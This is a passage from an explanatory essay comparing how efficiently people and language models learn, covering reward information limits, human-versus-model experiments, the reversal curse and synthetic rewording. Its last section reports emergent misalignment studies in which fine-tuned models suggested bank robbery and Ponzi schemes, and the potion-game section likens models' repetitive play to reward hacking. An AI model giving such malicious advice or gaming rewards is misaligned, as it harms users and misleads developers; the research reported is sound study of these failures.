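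Byrnes grants that the brain-size explanation is coherent but doesn't believe it. He notes that brains keep learning throughout life and plan with a learned model of the world, and that the cortex's circuits look nothing like a transformer's layers. These differences make it likely that people are on a different curve, as Patel says. If so, making today's models bigger won't close the gap, but a different algorithm might.

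### How little a pass-or-fail reward teaches

Reinforcement learning, which AI companies use after pretraining, seems even less efficient in theory. Suppose a model attempts a problem and receives only a grade of pass or fail. If it succeeds with probability p, the grade carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A pass-or-fail result gives at most 1 bit of information on average, at a success rate of 50%. A model that nearly always fails or nearly always passes learns little from another result of the usual kind. At a 1% success rate, a pass gives 6.6 bits but comes only once in a hundred attempts, while each failure gives about 0.014 bits, so the average is 0.08 bits per attempt.

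In his 2025 essay *bits per sample*, Patel compares this with supervised learning, in which the model sees the correct answer and learns −log₂ p bits from it:

| Success rate | Bits from a pass-or-fail grade | Bits from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.001% | 0.00018 | 16.6 |

Patel adds that a model needs about as much computing power to raise its success rate from 0.001% to 0.01% as from 0.01% to 0.1%, so it would spend most of its training at success rates where grades provide almost no information. His formulas also imply that grades are more informative than answers above 50%, but this is an artefact that doesn't affect the comparison at low success rates. He averages over passes and failures when measuring the information in grades, but counts only the surprise of the correct answer when measuring the information in answers.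 If a question has just two possible answers, a failing grade shows which one is right, so the grade and the answer must carry the same information at every success rate.

Long tasks make the problem worse. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates by how much. For most of pretraining, each token provides about 3 bits of information. A reasoning model may write over 10,000 tokens before it gets a grade, and Ord guesses that an agent may write a million on a task that would take a person an hour and a half. The grade provides less than one bit for all those tokens. Ord concludes that switching to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

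He notes that the figures are upper limits, so a system may learn less from either kind of training. He adds that developers can raise the limit for rewards by giving partial credit. He also points out that some bits are more useful than others, since knowing whether you completed a task helps more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Patel makes this last point too.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) uses that point to give the best reply to both essays. It notes that reinforcement learning on language models is remarkably quick in practice. A model can improve a lot in as few as ten updates, whereas pretraining achieves almost nothing in ten, and it can go from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in hundreds to thousands. The essay also says that training a model to predict every token of its own successful attempts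 provides many more bits but improves the model less. Its proposed explanation is that nearly all of those bits concern incidental wording and drown out the few that matter for success, whereas a reward concerns only success. The essay calls itself speculative and gives no measurements for these claims, but they still count against using bits per token to measure how fast a model gains skill.

The number game helps to explain why a few bits can be enough. Suppose a pretrained model has 64 equally likely ways of approaching a type of problem, and only one of them works. Picking out the right one takes log₂ 64 = 6 bits. At a success rate of 1 in 64, each grade supplies about 0.12 bits, so the model needs at least 50 or so attempts, which takes little compute. An untrained model that must find one particular sequence of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 faces 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities, so in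 practice it will never succeed. Reinforcement learning is efficient in the first case because pretraining has already narrowed the possibilities to 64.

Both sides accept this. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* agrees that rewards could never teach a model language from scratch, and that companies increasingly train models on examples of agent-like behaviour before reinforcement learning. The two sides disagree mostly about how far rewards can take a model beyond what it can already sometimes do.

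Ord suspects that the drawback of reinforcement learning will be a lack of breadth. Pretraining improved models on thousands of subjects that nobody had singled out, whereas reinforcement learning mostly improves the tasks that developers choose. He recalls that when DeepMind trained a system on one Atari game, this usually made it harder for the system to learn another. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used published results for OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that developers need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much computing power on each answer. The estimate concerns computing power rather than data, and it comes from a handful of models by one company, but it fits his view that rewards are an inefficient way to teach.

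People learn mainly from what they observe, rather than from whether they succeed. Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur on her second company, who learned much more from her first than the single bit of whether it failed. She saw which customers complained and which hires worked out, and she would have learned from this whatever the result. An AI agent also observes a lot while it works, such as error messages and file contents, and it can use all of this in context. Some of it may even reach the weights when developers train on the agent's successful attempts, in which case the limit of 1 bit per attempt is too low. But standard reinforcement learning doesn't train the agent to predict what it observes, so most of that information never becomes lasting knowledge.

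## Experiments that give people and models the same task

When people and models get the same task and the same examples, researchers can compare how they learn without converting a childhood's experience into tokens. People and models still start with different priors, and most of these experiments have used small puzzles and games. But the experiments measure learning much more directly than counts of words or miles driven do.

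### One example or four

Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, used a version of the guessing game in which the learner sees one to four numbers that share a concept, then judges whether each number from 1 to 100 belongs with them. The human answers came from a public dataset in which at least nine people judged each number. The researchers put the same 255 sets of examples in prompts to o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, so the model learned in context. They ran each set ten times.

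The researchers compared people and models with a program that follows Bayes' rule. The program weighs rules such as "multiples of 5" and ranges such as "20 to 30" by their prior probability and by how well they explain the examples, then averages their predictions. On a scale from 0 (identical answers) to 1 (the greatest possible difference), people's answers differed from the program's by 0.36 on average and o1-mini's by 0.56.

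Much of this gap came from sets with a single example. When people saw only the number 10, they thought that nearby numbers, and numbers that fit a rule such as "multiples of 5", might also belong. The model accepted little besides the number it had seen. Its answers moved closer to the program's as it saw more examples, and with four they were about as close as people's.

Bazigaran and Sohn think o1-mini picks whichever concept makes the examples most probable, regardless of how plausible the concept was beforehand. Of the variants of their program, the one that works this way matched o1-mini best (a difference of 0.42) and people worst (a difference of 0.66). Such a learner needs several examples to find a rule. If its only example is the number 16, a range containing just 16 fits better than any rule. No narrow range covers 2, 8, 16 and 64, so the powers of two fit those examples best.

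However, there is no correct way to generalise from a single example. A learner that sees 10 and rejects 20 is being cautious. The Bayesian program is a natural standard partly because earlier work showed that it predicts human answers. So the experiment shows that o1-mini generalises less readily from one example than people do, which isn't quite the same as generalising worse. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 8B generalised more weakly than o1-mini. All four models date from 2024, and Bazigaran and Sohn call for tests of more recent ones.

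### Working out what the examples imply

A task with right and wrong answers gives clearer evidence. Han and McClelland taught people and models an invented ranking of five famous Americans by chess ability. Suppose the ranking starts with Lincoln, Presley and Kennedy. The learner practises true-or-false sentences about neighbours in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is better at chess than Presley", and always sees each pair of names in the same order. The test adds reversals, such as "Presley is worse at chess than Lincoln", and sentences that require a chain of reasoning, such as "Lincoln is better at chess than Kennedy".

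The researchers recruited 72 people, who went through the eight practice sentences 20 times and saw the correct answer after each mistake. They also fine-tuned three openly available models (Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek 67B) on the same sentences, so the models learned through changes to their weights. People needed ten repetitions on average to exceed 90% accuracy, while the fine-tuned models needed 35. When the sentences were in the prompt instead, the same models exceeded 90% within two repetitions.

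A ratio of 35 to ten is far smaller than the ratios of tens of thousands to one from counting words. It also depends on the fine-tuning settings, which the researchers chose after a light search. A pretrained model is therefore not dramatically slower than a person at learning a few sentences about familiar names.

The fine-tuned models did worse at using what they had learned. People got 90% of the test sentences right when the ranking put Einstein above Presley, and 86% with the less believable ranking, which put Presley above Einstein. The models got 79% and 73%. These figures overstate how well the models generalised, because a fifth of the test sentences were the practice sentences, which they answered almost perfectly. On the new sentences alone, they got about 73% and 66%. Guessing would give 50%, and the models did no better than that on reversals.

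The human figures are also somewhat inflated, because Han and McClelland excluded the 18 people who hadn't learned the practice sentences well enough. But better memory can't explain the gap, because the fine-tuned models remembered the practice sentences better than the remaining 54 people did.

Just over half of the 54 human learners reported that they had the whole ranking in mind while they were learning, though nobody had told them to do this. The others seem to have memorised the sentences separately and combined the relevant ones when a question required it. Those who had the ranking in mind scored about ten percentage points higher and answered faster, with the biggest advantage on sentences that required a chain of reasoning. A person who has already put five names in order can answer any question about two of them by checking which comes first.

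Models didn't do this even when all the practice sentences were in the prompt and they could reason in writing before answering. They did better this way than after fine-tuning, but still worse than people. With the finished ranking in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B answered almost perfectly, so it could use a ranking but had not built a good enough one itself.

This looks more like a missing study habit than an inability to learn. Lampinen and colleagues got much better results from fine-tuning after they had a model write out inferences from the training data, much as the rankers did in their heads. Developers may therefore be able to add the habit without changing how training adjusts the weights. The three models are also fairly old, and none had the extensive reinforcement learning that produces today's reasoning models, so a newer model might well write out the ranking unprompted.

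### Choosing what to learn

In both experiments, the researchers chose which examples the learner saw. An agent at work has to choose many of its own experiences, and some models do this badly.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people on a potion-brewing game. Each of six potions has a secret recipe, a sequence of two or four ingredients. After 12 practice attempts, the player makes 144 more, choosing which potion to try each time and seeing whether the flask fills. A surprise test then covers all six potions, including any the player never chose, and two new potions whose recipes the player can infer from the others. People received no extra reward for learning the recipes. Each model played 50 times and learned in context from a written record of its earlier attempts.

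| Learner | Correct while learning | Correct in the test on the six potions | Chose the same potion as on the previous attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% |

(Centaur is a model that its developers fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments so that it would behave like a person.)

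GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B beat people during learning and then did far worse in the test. In its median run, GPT-5 was right on every attempt while learning, but only about 17% of the time in the test, which is one potion in six. A player that found one easy recipe and repeated it 144 times would get exactly these scores, so repetition seems a simpler explanation than forgetting or a failure to generalise. Molinaro and colleagues compare this behaviour to reward hacking, in which a system exploits an easy source of reward instead of doing what its designers wanted. However, the instructions didn't ask anyone to learn all the recipes, though people explored anyway.

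Gemini 2.5 Pro also explored, and it learned far more than people did in the same number of attempts. This is a counterexample to the claim that language models always need more experience than people. But the game doesn't require much sample efficiency. Four ingredients allow 12 ordered pairs and 24 orderings of all four. In the version that the researchers print in full, four potions need two ingredients and two need four, so a player could find every recipe by brute force in 4 × 12 + 2 × 24 = 96 attempts. The hard part is keeping track of what one has tried, and the models had a complete record while people had to rely on memory. On the two new potions, where a record alone wasn't enough, people got 15% right and Gemini got 9%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

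Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the test scores of GPT-5 and Qwen3 only a little, to 32% and 38%. A newer model, GPT-5.4, did the task on a copy of the website that people had used. It got 27% right while learning and 18% in the test, and it tended to repeat the same ingredients whether or not they had worked. This result is hard to interpret because some of the failures may have come from having to operate a website, but it gives no sign that newer models explore better.

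### Learning from lessons

People learn a lot from teachers, and most comparisons leave this out. Zhao, Fountas and Wang (2026), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?*, built a system that learns chess openings from YouTube videos. A model first writes questions about each video and keeps those it can't answer without the video. It then writes a textbook from the material, tests itself on the questions, and revises the chapters behind its wrong answers, keeping a revision only if it raises the score. To answer a new question, a model reads the table of contents and opens up to three chapters. The weights never change, so the system learns in context, with a lasting external memory.

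The researchers tested the system on 110 multiple-choice questions about videos it hadn't seen. After 48 training videos (about 15 hours), scores rose from 37% to 65% for GPT-5.2, from 32% to 61% for Kimi K2.5, from 48% to 72% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 37% to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a separate comparison, the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 58% to 72%. Simply searching the transcripts of all 48 videos did not improve GPT-5.2's score. As with the chess ranking, the models had the information in both cases but did much better once it was organised.

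For each 13-minute video, building the textbook with Gemini 3 Flash took an average of 102 model calls and 245,000 input tokens, and cost about 38 cents. This is another case in which computing power partly makes up for scarce data.

Zhao and colleagues also collected human answers after 12, 24, 36 and 48 videos. The system stayed below the human scores, and the human results suggested that a few videos, or often a single good one, were enough to learn an opening. This fits the premise, but the evidence is thin and best treated as an anecdote. The researchers appear to have answered the questions themselves, and they warn that this small-scale comparison is not a statistically representative estimate of human performance. Someone who already plays chess well would also need fewer videos, regardless of how efficiently they learn.

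### Taking away people's prior knowledge

These experiments don't explain why people do better when they do. People might have a better learning method, or they might have more relevant knowledge. One way to find out is to make their knowledge useless and see how much they slow down.

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tested people and models on a simple game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They made versions that changed how things looked, or in one case how the ladders worked, but kept the layout and the shortest solution the same. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

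| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Ladders require an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Objects appear as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Dangerous things look pleasant, and useful things look dangerous | 6.1 minutes |
| Empty space has textures, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes |
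| Plain blocks appear among many decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes |
| No visual cues about objects at all | about 20 minutes |

People depended less on knowing what a key or a spike is than on two much more general assumptions: that distinct objects are worth investigating, and that things that look alike behave alike. Without any of these cues, people took about 11 times as long, died about 40 times instead of three, and moved around almost at random. The true slowdown was probably larger, because many participants gave up before finishing and the researchers set a 30-minute limit.

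The experiment also tested reinforcement learning agents, which started from scratch and learned by updating their weights. The full game was too hard for them, so Dubey and colleagues used a smaller one. Forty people finished it after about 3,000 key inputs, and another forty finished a version with meaningless textures after about 6,500. An agent with a built-in reward for exploring needed about 4 million inputs for either version, which is about 1,300 times as many as people needed with familiar textures and about 600 times as many as they needed with meaningless ones.

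Removing the cues reduced people's advantage but left it very large. If the 11-fold slowdown from the full game carried over to the smaller one, people would still be about 120 times as efficient as the agent. That is a rough extrapolation, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the learning method, because the players still knew a lot, including that things fall down, that the left arrow moves a character left, and that games have goals. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they found the game extremely hard themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

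Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random found hidden rewards along the way and collected almost four times as much as the people did.

### Giving a program human-like assumptions

The opposite experiment is to give a machine some of the knowledge that people have. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) describe a program called EMPA. Its built-in assumptions are that a game contains objects of different types, that objects of the same type behave alike, that some chase or avoid others, and that contact between two types always has the same effect, such as pushing, destroying or picking up. EMPA uses Bayes' rule to infer the rules of a particular game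 from what it observes, then uses the resulting description as a world model to plan its moves. It learns by changing this explicit description, rather than by changing a network's weights or learning in context.

The researchers tested EMPA and 300 people on 90 games, with 20 people per game. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, so people couldn't rely on recognising keys or monsters. The measure of learning efficiency was

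(levels completed ÷ levels in the game) × (levels completed ÷ steps taken).

EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and it beat them on roughly two-thirds. Double DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning program that starts without such knowledge, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game about pushing boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps. Double DQN took 250,000 steps to solve two and hadn't solved the other three after a million.

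One reason for EMPA's speed is that its assumptions leave so little to learn. With ten types of object, its language can describe more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ different games. That sounds like a lot, but picking one of them takes only

log₂(3.6 × 10³⁷) ≈ 125 bits,

and every step shows the program where all the objects are and which of them have touched. Double DQN has to find a good way of playing among a far larger set of possibilities.

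The comparison also favours EMPA. It received a list of objects and their positions, whereas people had to look at a screen. More importantly, it described games in a subset of the language they were written in, so it started with assumptions that fit the games, like the program that starts with the assumption that braking distance grows with the square of speed. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work as well where a program's assumptions fit the environment less closely.

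### Learning method or prior knowledge

The two game studies make it very likely that prior knowledge explains a large part of the gap between people and programs that learn a game from scratch. People became much slower without their usual cues, and a program became about as fast as people once it had suitable assumptions. The same assumptions mattered in both studies, since EMPA is built on the assumptions that objects are worth investigating and that similar objects behave alike.

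But knowledge about how games work wasn't enough. Tsividis and colleagues also tested versions of EMPA that kept its assumptions about objects and rules but explored at random. These versions failed at many games, about as often as Double DQN did, because a program moving at random rarely picks up a key, carries it past several dangers and opens a door. The full program seeks out contact between types of object that it hasn't yet seen touch. This strategy is part of its learning method, but it works only because the program already divides the world into types of object. The method and the prior depend on each other, so it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the human advantage.

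Neither study included a pretrained language model, so they provide only limited evidence about the premise. A modern model has read many descriptions of keys, doors and ladders, so it starts out knowing more than Double DQN did. Missing facts also can't explain why fine-tuned models did worse than people on the chess ranking, because the names were familiar to both and the ranking was new to both. The people who did best put the facts in order as they learned them. They may have picked up this habit over years of school, in which case it is also a kind of prior, about how to study rather than about the world.

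Even if prior knowledge explains the gap between people and models, it may still be hard to supply. EMPA's designers could write down the right assumptions because they knew what kinds of rules a game could have. Nobody can do the same for an office or a laboratory, so a general agent would have to learn most of its assumptions from data. Tsividis and colleagues leave open how far a machine can do that from experience alone.

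## Experiments on what models take from single documents and narrow training

To measure how much a language model learns from one document, researchers usually invent a fact, so that the model can't have learned it elsewhere. They insert the fact into the training text a chosen number of times, with or without changes of wording, and test whether the model can recall it and draw conclusions from it. *FictionalQA* (2025) supplies invented events for this purpose, each described in documents of several styles. *Hubble* (2025) inserted biographies and test questions into the pretraining data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, which trained on 100 billion tokens.

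### How often a fact has to appear

Another approach is to count how often real facts occur in a corpus. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight models on the same 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia text. Each of four designs had a smaller version (about 200 million parameters) and a larger one (about 400 million). For every fact in a multiple-choice test, the researchers counted the sentences in the corpus that mention both the subject and the correct answer, such as the Boeing 747 and the company that makes it.

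| Design | Rare facts, smaller model | Rare facts, larger model | Frequent facts, smaller model | Frequent facts, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 26.2% | 28.6% | 83.4% | 87.5% |
| Llama | 29.1% | 32.7% | 88.7% | 85.4% |
| xLSTM | 26.4% | 29.0% | 79.4% | 82.2% |
| Mamba2 | 26.8% | 30.5% | 82.2% | 81.4% |

(Rare facts are those with fewer than 1,024 matching sentences.)

The larger model knew more of the rare facts in every design, but size made no consistent difference for frequent facts. To summarise each model's sample efficiency in one number, the researchers fitted a curve for the chance of a correct answer after x mentions:

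chance = 1 − 0.88/(1 + x)^α

A higher α means that the model gains more from each mention. The smaller Llama model has an α of 0.103 and the larger one 0.120. By this curve, the larger model correctly answers 49% of questions about facts with 100 mentions, and the smaller one needs about 215 mentions to do as well. So 1.7 times as many parameters had roughly the same effect as twice as many mentions. This comparison is only rough because the curve fits frequent facts badly. It predicts 62% for the larger model after 1,000 mentions, far below the 85% in the table.

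This agrees with the claim that bigger models learn more from each token. But Christoph and colleagues leave open whether the trend continues above a billion parameters, and leading models are thousands of times larger than theirs. Their count also doesn't separate repetition from variety, because Wikipedia mentions famous facts more often than obscure ones and also words them in more ways. The invented-fact experiments can separate the two, and they suggest that variety matters more.

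### Storing a fact and retrieving it

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, show that a model can learn a fact from something it has read and still be unable to answer a question about it. They taught two copies of a small model, Pythia-410M, 1,000 capitals of invented countries. One copy saw each capital in five formats, including a question and a short dialogue. The other saw only statements such as "The capital of A is B." They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements.

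Afterwards, both copies could complete the statements almost perfectly. They were then tested with a list entry, "- Capital of X:", which neither had seen in training. The copy with experience of five formats answered 97.7% correctly, and the other answered 0.0%. The second copy still scored zero after four times as much training on the new facts. In a related run with five types of fact, changing the end of the prompt from a colon to "is" raised the score for capitals from 0.2% to 81.4%. The model had stored the capitals but could rarely retrieve them when the prompt ended in a colon.

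The earlier lessons helped even when they were false. After lessons that paired every country with the wrong capital, the model still answered 68% of questions about the new capitals correctly, averaged over two unfamiliar formats. After lessons about currencies, it answered 94% correctly. The model carried over a habit of retrieving facts in response to different kinds of request, which is a prior in the sense used earlier. But even the better copy got only 16.5% on "X's capital is", which shares little wording with the five formats.

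Forgotten facts also left a trace in O'Neill and colleagues' twenty-fact experiment. When the model failed every question about a fact it had learned from repeated sentences, about 69% of the original increase in the probability of the taught sentence typically remained. How well an earlier fact survived depended on how the researchers taught the later ones. The model correctly answered 8 to 9% of questions about the earlier fact when they used repeated sentences for the later facts, and 44 to 48% when they used varied examples. How they had taught the earlier fact made no clear difference.

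These results make the premise slightly less worrying, since models take more from a document than a simple quiz shows. In practice, though, an agent that has stored a safety instruction but can't retrieve it when someone phrases the question differently is not much better than one that never read it.

### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (2023) reported the best-known failure of this kind. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent and asked for the child, it was right only 33% of the time. For instance, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son.

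A person who knows that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer can work out with a moment's thought that Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise. A language model doesn't make this inference, because of how it is trained. Training on the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" adjusts the weights to make "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" more probable after text that contains "Tom Cruise". Nothing in this step directly makes "Tom Cruise" more probable after "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives this explanation, and *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that training on one direction does not teach the model the other.

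Tests on real celebrities are hard to interpret, partly because OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals, although openly available models without such training showed the same pattern. A cleaner test used invented people, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), a model trained on text that gave her name before the description assigned her name no higher a probability than random words when prompted with the description.

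Lampinen and colleagues tested a fine-tuned model on the same invented celebrities, giving it one right name and three wrong ones to choose from, so guessing would have scored 25%. The model scored far lower because it always preferred names it had seen at the end of a sentence during training, whatever the question. So fine-tuning had taught it a general pattern about which names tend to come last, but that was the wrong pattern for answering the questions.

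Researchers can now largely remove the symptom by changing what the model has to predict. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared ordinary next-token training with methods that train the model to fill in words hidden anywhere in a sentence. Next-token training scored near zero on held-out reversals, even though the training data showed most of the other facts in both directions. Filling in hidden words raised the score on the invented celebrities to 86.4% for BERT-Large, an older model built for that task, and to 45.0% for Gemma 3 4B, a chatbot-style model.

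But the improvement vanished when the blanks never covered the celebrity's name. The models succeeded only if they had practised predicting the name from the description, which is essentially the reversed question. In both models, the internal states for a fact and its reverse were about as different as those for separate facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store two entries instead of one fact that they can read in either direction, though their tests would miss a complicated connection between the two. If they're right, blanking out the name in training helps models answer reversed questions without teaching them to reverse facts they learned in one direction.

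### The same information in the prompt

As with the celebrity descriptions, Lampinen and colleagues found that their model drew other inferences better when the information was in the prompt than when the model was fine-tuned on it. One test used pairs of statements in nonsense words, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", and checked whether the model would conclude that all troff are yomp. After fine-tuning, the model did somewhat better than chance, perhaps because simply associating words that occur together gives the right answer in easy cases. It did much better with the statements in the prompt.

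Putting documents in the prompt also worked better than training on them when the task was a made-up mathematical procedure resembling differentiation. The researchers showed the model some combinations of rules and tested it on others. The advantage was largest when there were few examples. It didn't come from having more data in the prompt, since the researchers included only an eighth of the documents for the largest datasets. Longer prompts confused the model.

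All these comparisons used one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now old. The gap is still informative because the same network makes an inference in one case and misses it in the other. The model can reason from "A's mother is B" to "B's child is A", but training on the first sentence stores the fact without applying that ability.

One remedy O'Neill and colleagues tried was distillation, in which one copy of a model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). Only the teacher had the new fact in its prompt. After being taught twenty facts, students trained on answers written by the teacher correctly answered 13% of questions about the earlier facts. Students that wrote their own answers and learned to imitate the teacher's probabilities got 27% or 31%, depending on the exact method. None of these methods reached the 46% that direct training on varied examples had achieved.

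### Why rewording helps and what it costs

Each new wording makes the model predict a different part of the fact from different cues. "Daphne Barrington directed the film" trains it to predict the film from the name, and "The film's director is Daphne Barrington" trains the reverse. The rewordings also make the model less likely to tie the fact to incidental phrasing, such as the word just before the answer.

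Rewording a fact helped models use it even when none of the new versions gave away the test answers. O'Neill and colleagues trained on 24 prompts that only restated the fact or asked for it, without any example of applying it, and the gap between reciting the fact and using it still shrank from 27.4 percentage points to 5.4. The results in *FictionalQA* are consistent with this, since models improved least on its questions after training on bare lists of facts, and they remembered more from varied documents.

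Training on reworded copies of a document doesn't improve every kind of recall. In *Hubble*, when the test supplied the surrounding text, the 8-billion-parameter model picked out personal details with 100% accuracy after training on repeated copies of a biography, and 89% after training on reworded copies. When the test gave only the person's name, the model trained on reworded copies did better. Recall from a name alone is more useful, because people rarely quote the original document when they ask about it. But the 1-billion-parameter model couldn't produce the details in its own words after the same training, so rewording seems to help only if the model is large enough. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) found a related limit. As researchers added more invented facts, their model began to fail on reworded questions before it failed on direct ones.

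Training on many rewordings of each document takes more computing power. *User as Engram* (2026) gives a tiny example with four facts and five test wordings for each. Writing a fact into the model in one wording let it answer half of the test wordings correctly. Writing in all five made every answer correct but took five times as much computation, and this result shows coverage more than generalisation because the model was tested on the same wordings that the researchers had written in. If a developer made 24 versions of every document in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the model would have to train on 360 trillion tokens, and another model would have to write most of them first. Making that many versions is practical for a company's manuals but hardly for the whole internet.

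Choosing the right kind of rewording can reduce how much is needed. Jang and colleagues found that showing 5% of the facts in other formats, such as questions, let their model answer 38% of list prompts about facts it had seen only as statements. Rewording the same share as ordinary sentences let it answer only 0.3%. A model could therefore use a small varied set to learn how to retrieve facts, and then learn new facts from plain statements.

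Rewording uses computation to make existing information easier to use, as a student does by rewriting lecture notes, but it adds no information about the world. The model learns from far fewer original documents but may train on many more tokens, so whether it is more sample-efficient depends on which of the two is counted. Because rewording lets a model learn from fewer original documents, synthetic data is a serious candidate for closing part of the sample-efficiency gap between models and people.

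### One mathematics problem

The experiments so far fit the premise fairly well, but some narrow training has very broad effects. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model already specialised in mathematics, on a single geometry problem with a pass-or-fail reward. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same score.

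An algebra problem worked about as well, and it is an easy one. The pressure of wind on a sail is P = kAV³, where A is the area and V the wind speed. A speed of 8 and an area of 2 give a pressure of 4, so

k = 4 ÷ (2 × 8³) = 1/256.

A pressure of 32 on an area of 4 then requires V³ = 32 × 256 ÷ 4 = 2,048, so V is about 12.7. Before any training on the problem, the model gave 12.7 in 57.8% of its attempts. The answer key listed 12.8, which is slightly wrong.

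Most of the evidence suggests that the model didn't learn much mathematics from this. When the researchers trained it with no reward, only a term that encourages varied output, its MATH500 score rose to 63.4%. About 27 of the 38 percentage points can therefore come from training that contains no information about correct answers. Rewarding the absurd answer 929725, which the model never produced, gave 64.4% when the researchers kept the term for varied output. Part of the gain came from fixing the form of the model's answers. In one case, the original model repeated a stray word and never stated a result.

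Results for Llama 3.2 3B, which doesn't specialise in mathematics, support the same conclusion. Training on one problem raised its score only from 40.8% to 45.8%, and training on 1,209 problems instead raised it to 43.2%. If the method taught mathematics from scratch, a model with less mathematical training should have had more to gain.

Some of the gain may be real learning. The correct reward added roughly another ten points, and Wang, Yang and colleagues report that training on some problems brought clear improvement beyond the fixes to form. The average score on six mathematics tests rose by another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 of training on the geometry problem, long after the model could solve it. The model may have become more reliable at choosing methods it could already use. Calling this "learning from one example" is still misleading in one respect, because the model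 attempted its one problem 1,024 times per step, or about 2 million times over 2,000 steps.

The training probably brought out skill the model already had, and perhaps refined it somewhat. The result is still evidence that narrow training can have broader effects. Practice on geometry improved performance on algebra, and scores on a test of non-mathematical science questions rose from 48.0% to 55.8%.

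### Bad advice that spreads

Narrow training can also bring out unwanted behaviour. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, using a dataset of 6,000 programming requests. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code presented as educational.

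In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got similar results at OpenAI by training models on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, again with 6,000 requests per subject. Training on correct advice in the same subjects had no such effect. When a user needed money quickly, GPT-4o trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

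The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. A reward carries so little information that it is unlikely to have described a malicious character in detail, so the model presumably had one available already. The researchers found patterns in GPT-4o's internal activity that seem to correspond to such characters. Strengthening one of these patterns, which they call the toxic persona, made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

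Later work supports this explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a similar set of patterns in a model before any fine-tuning. Blocking them during fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the model without fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how badly it would answer particular questions afterwards. As with the mathematics problem, fine-tuning seems to have selected something already present from pretraining.

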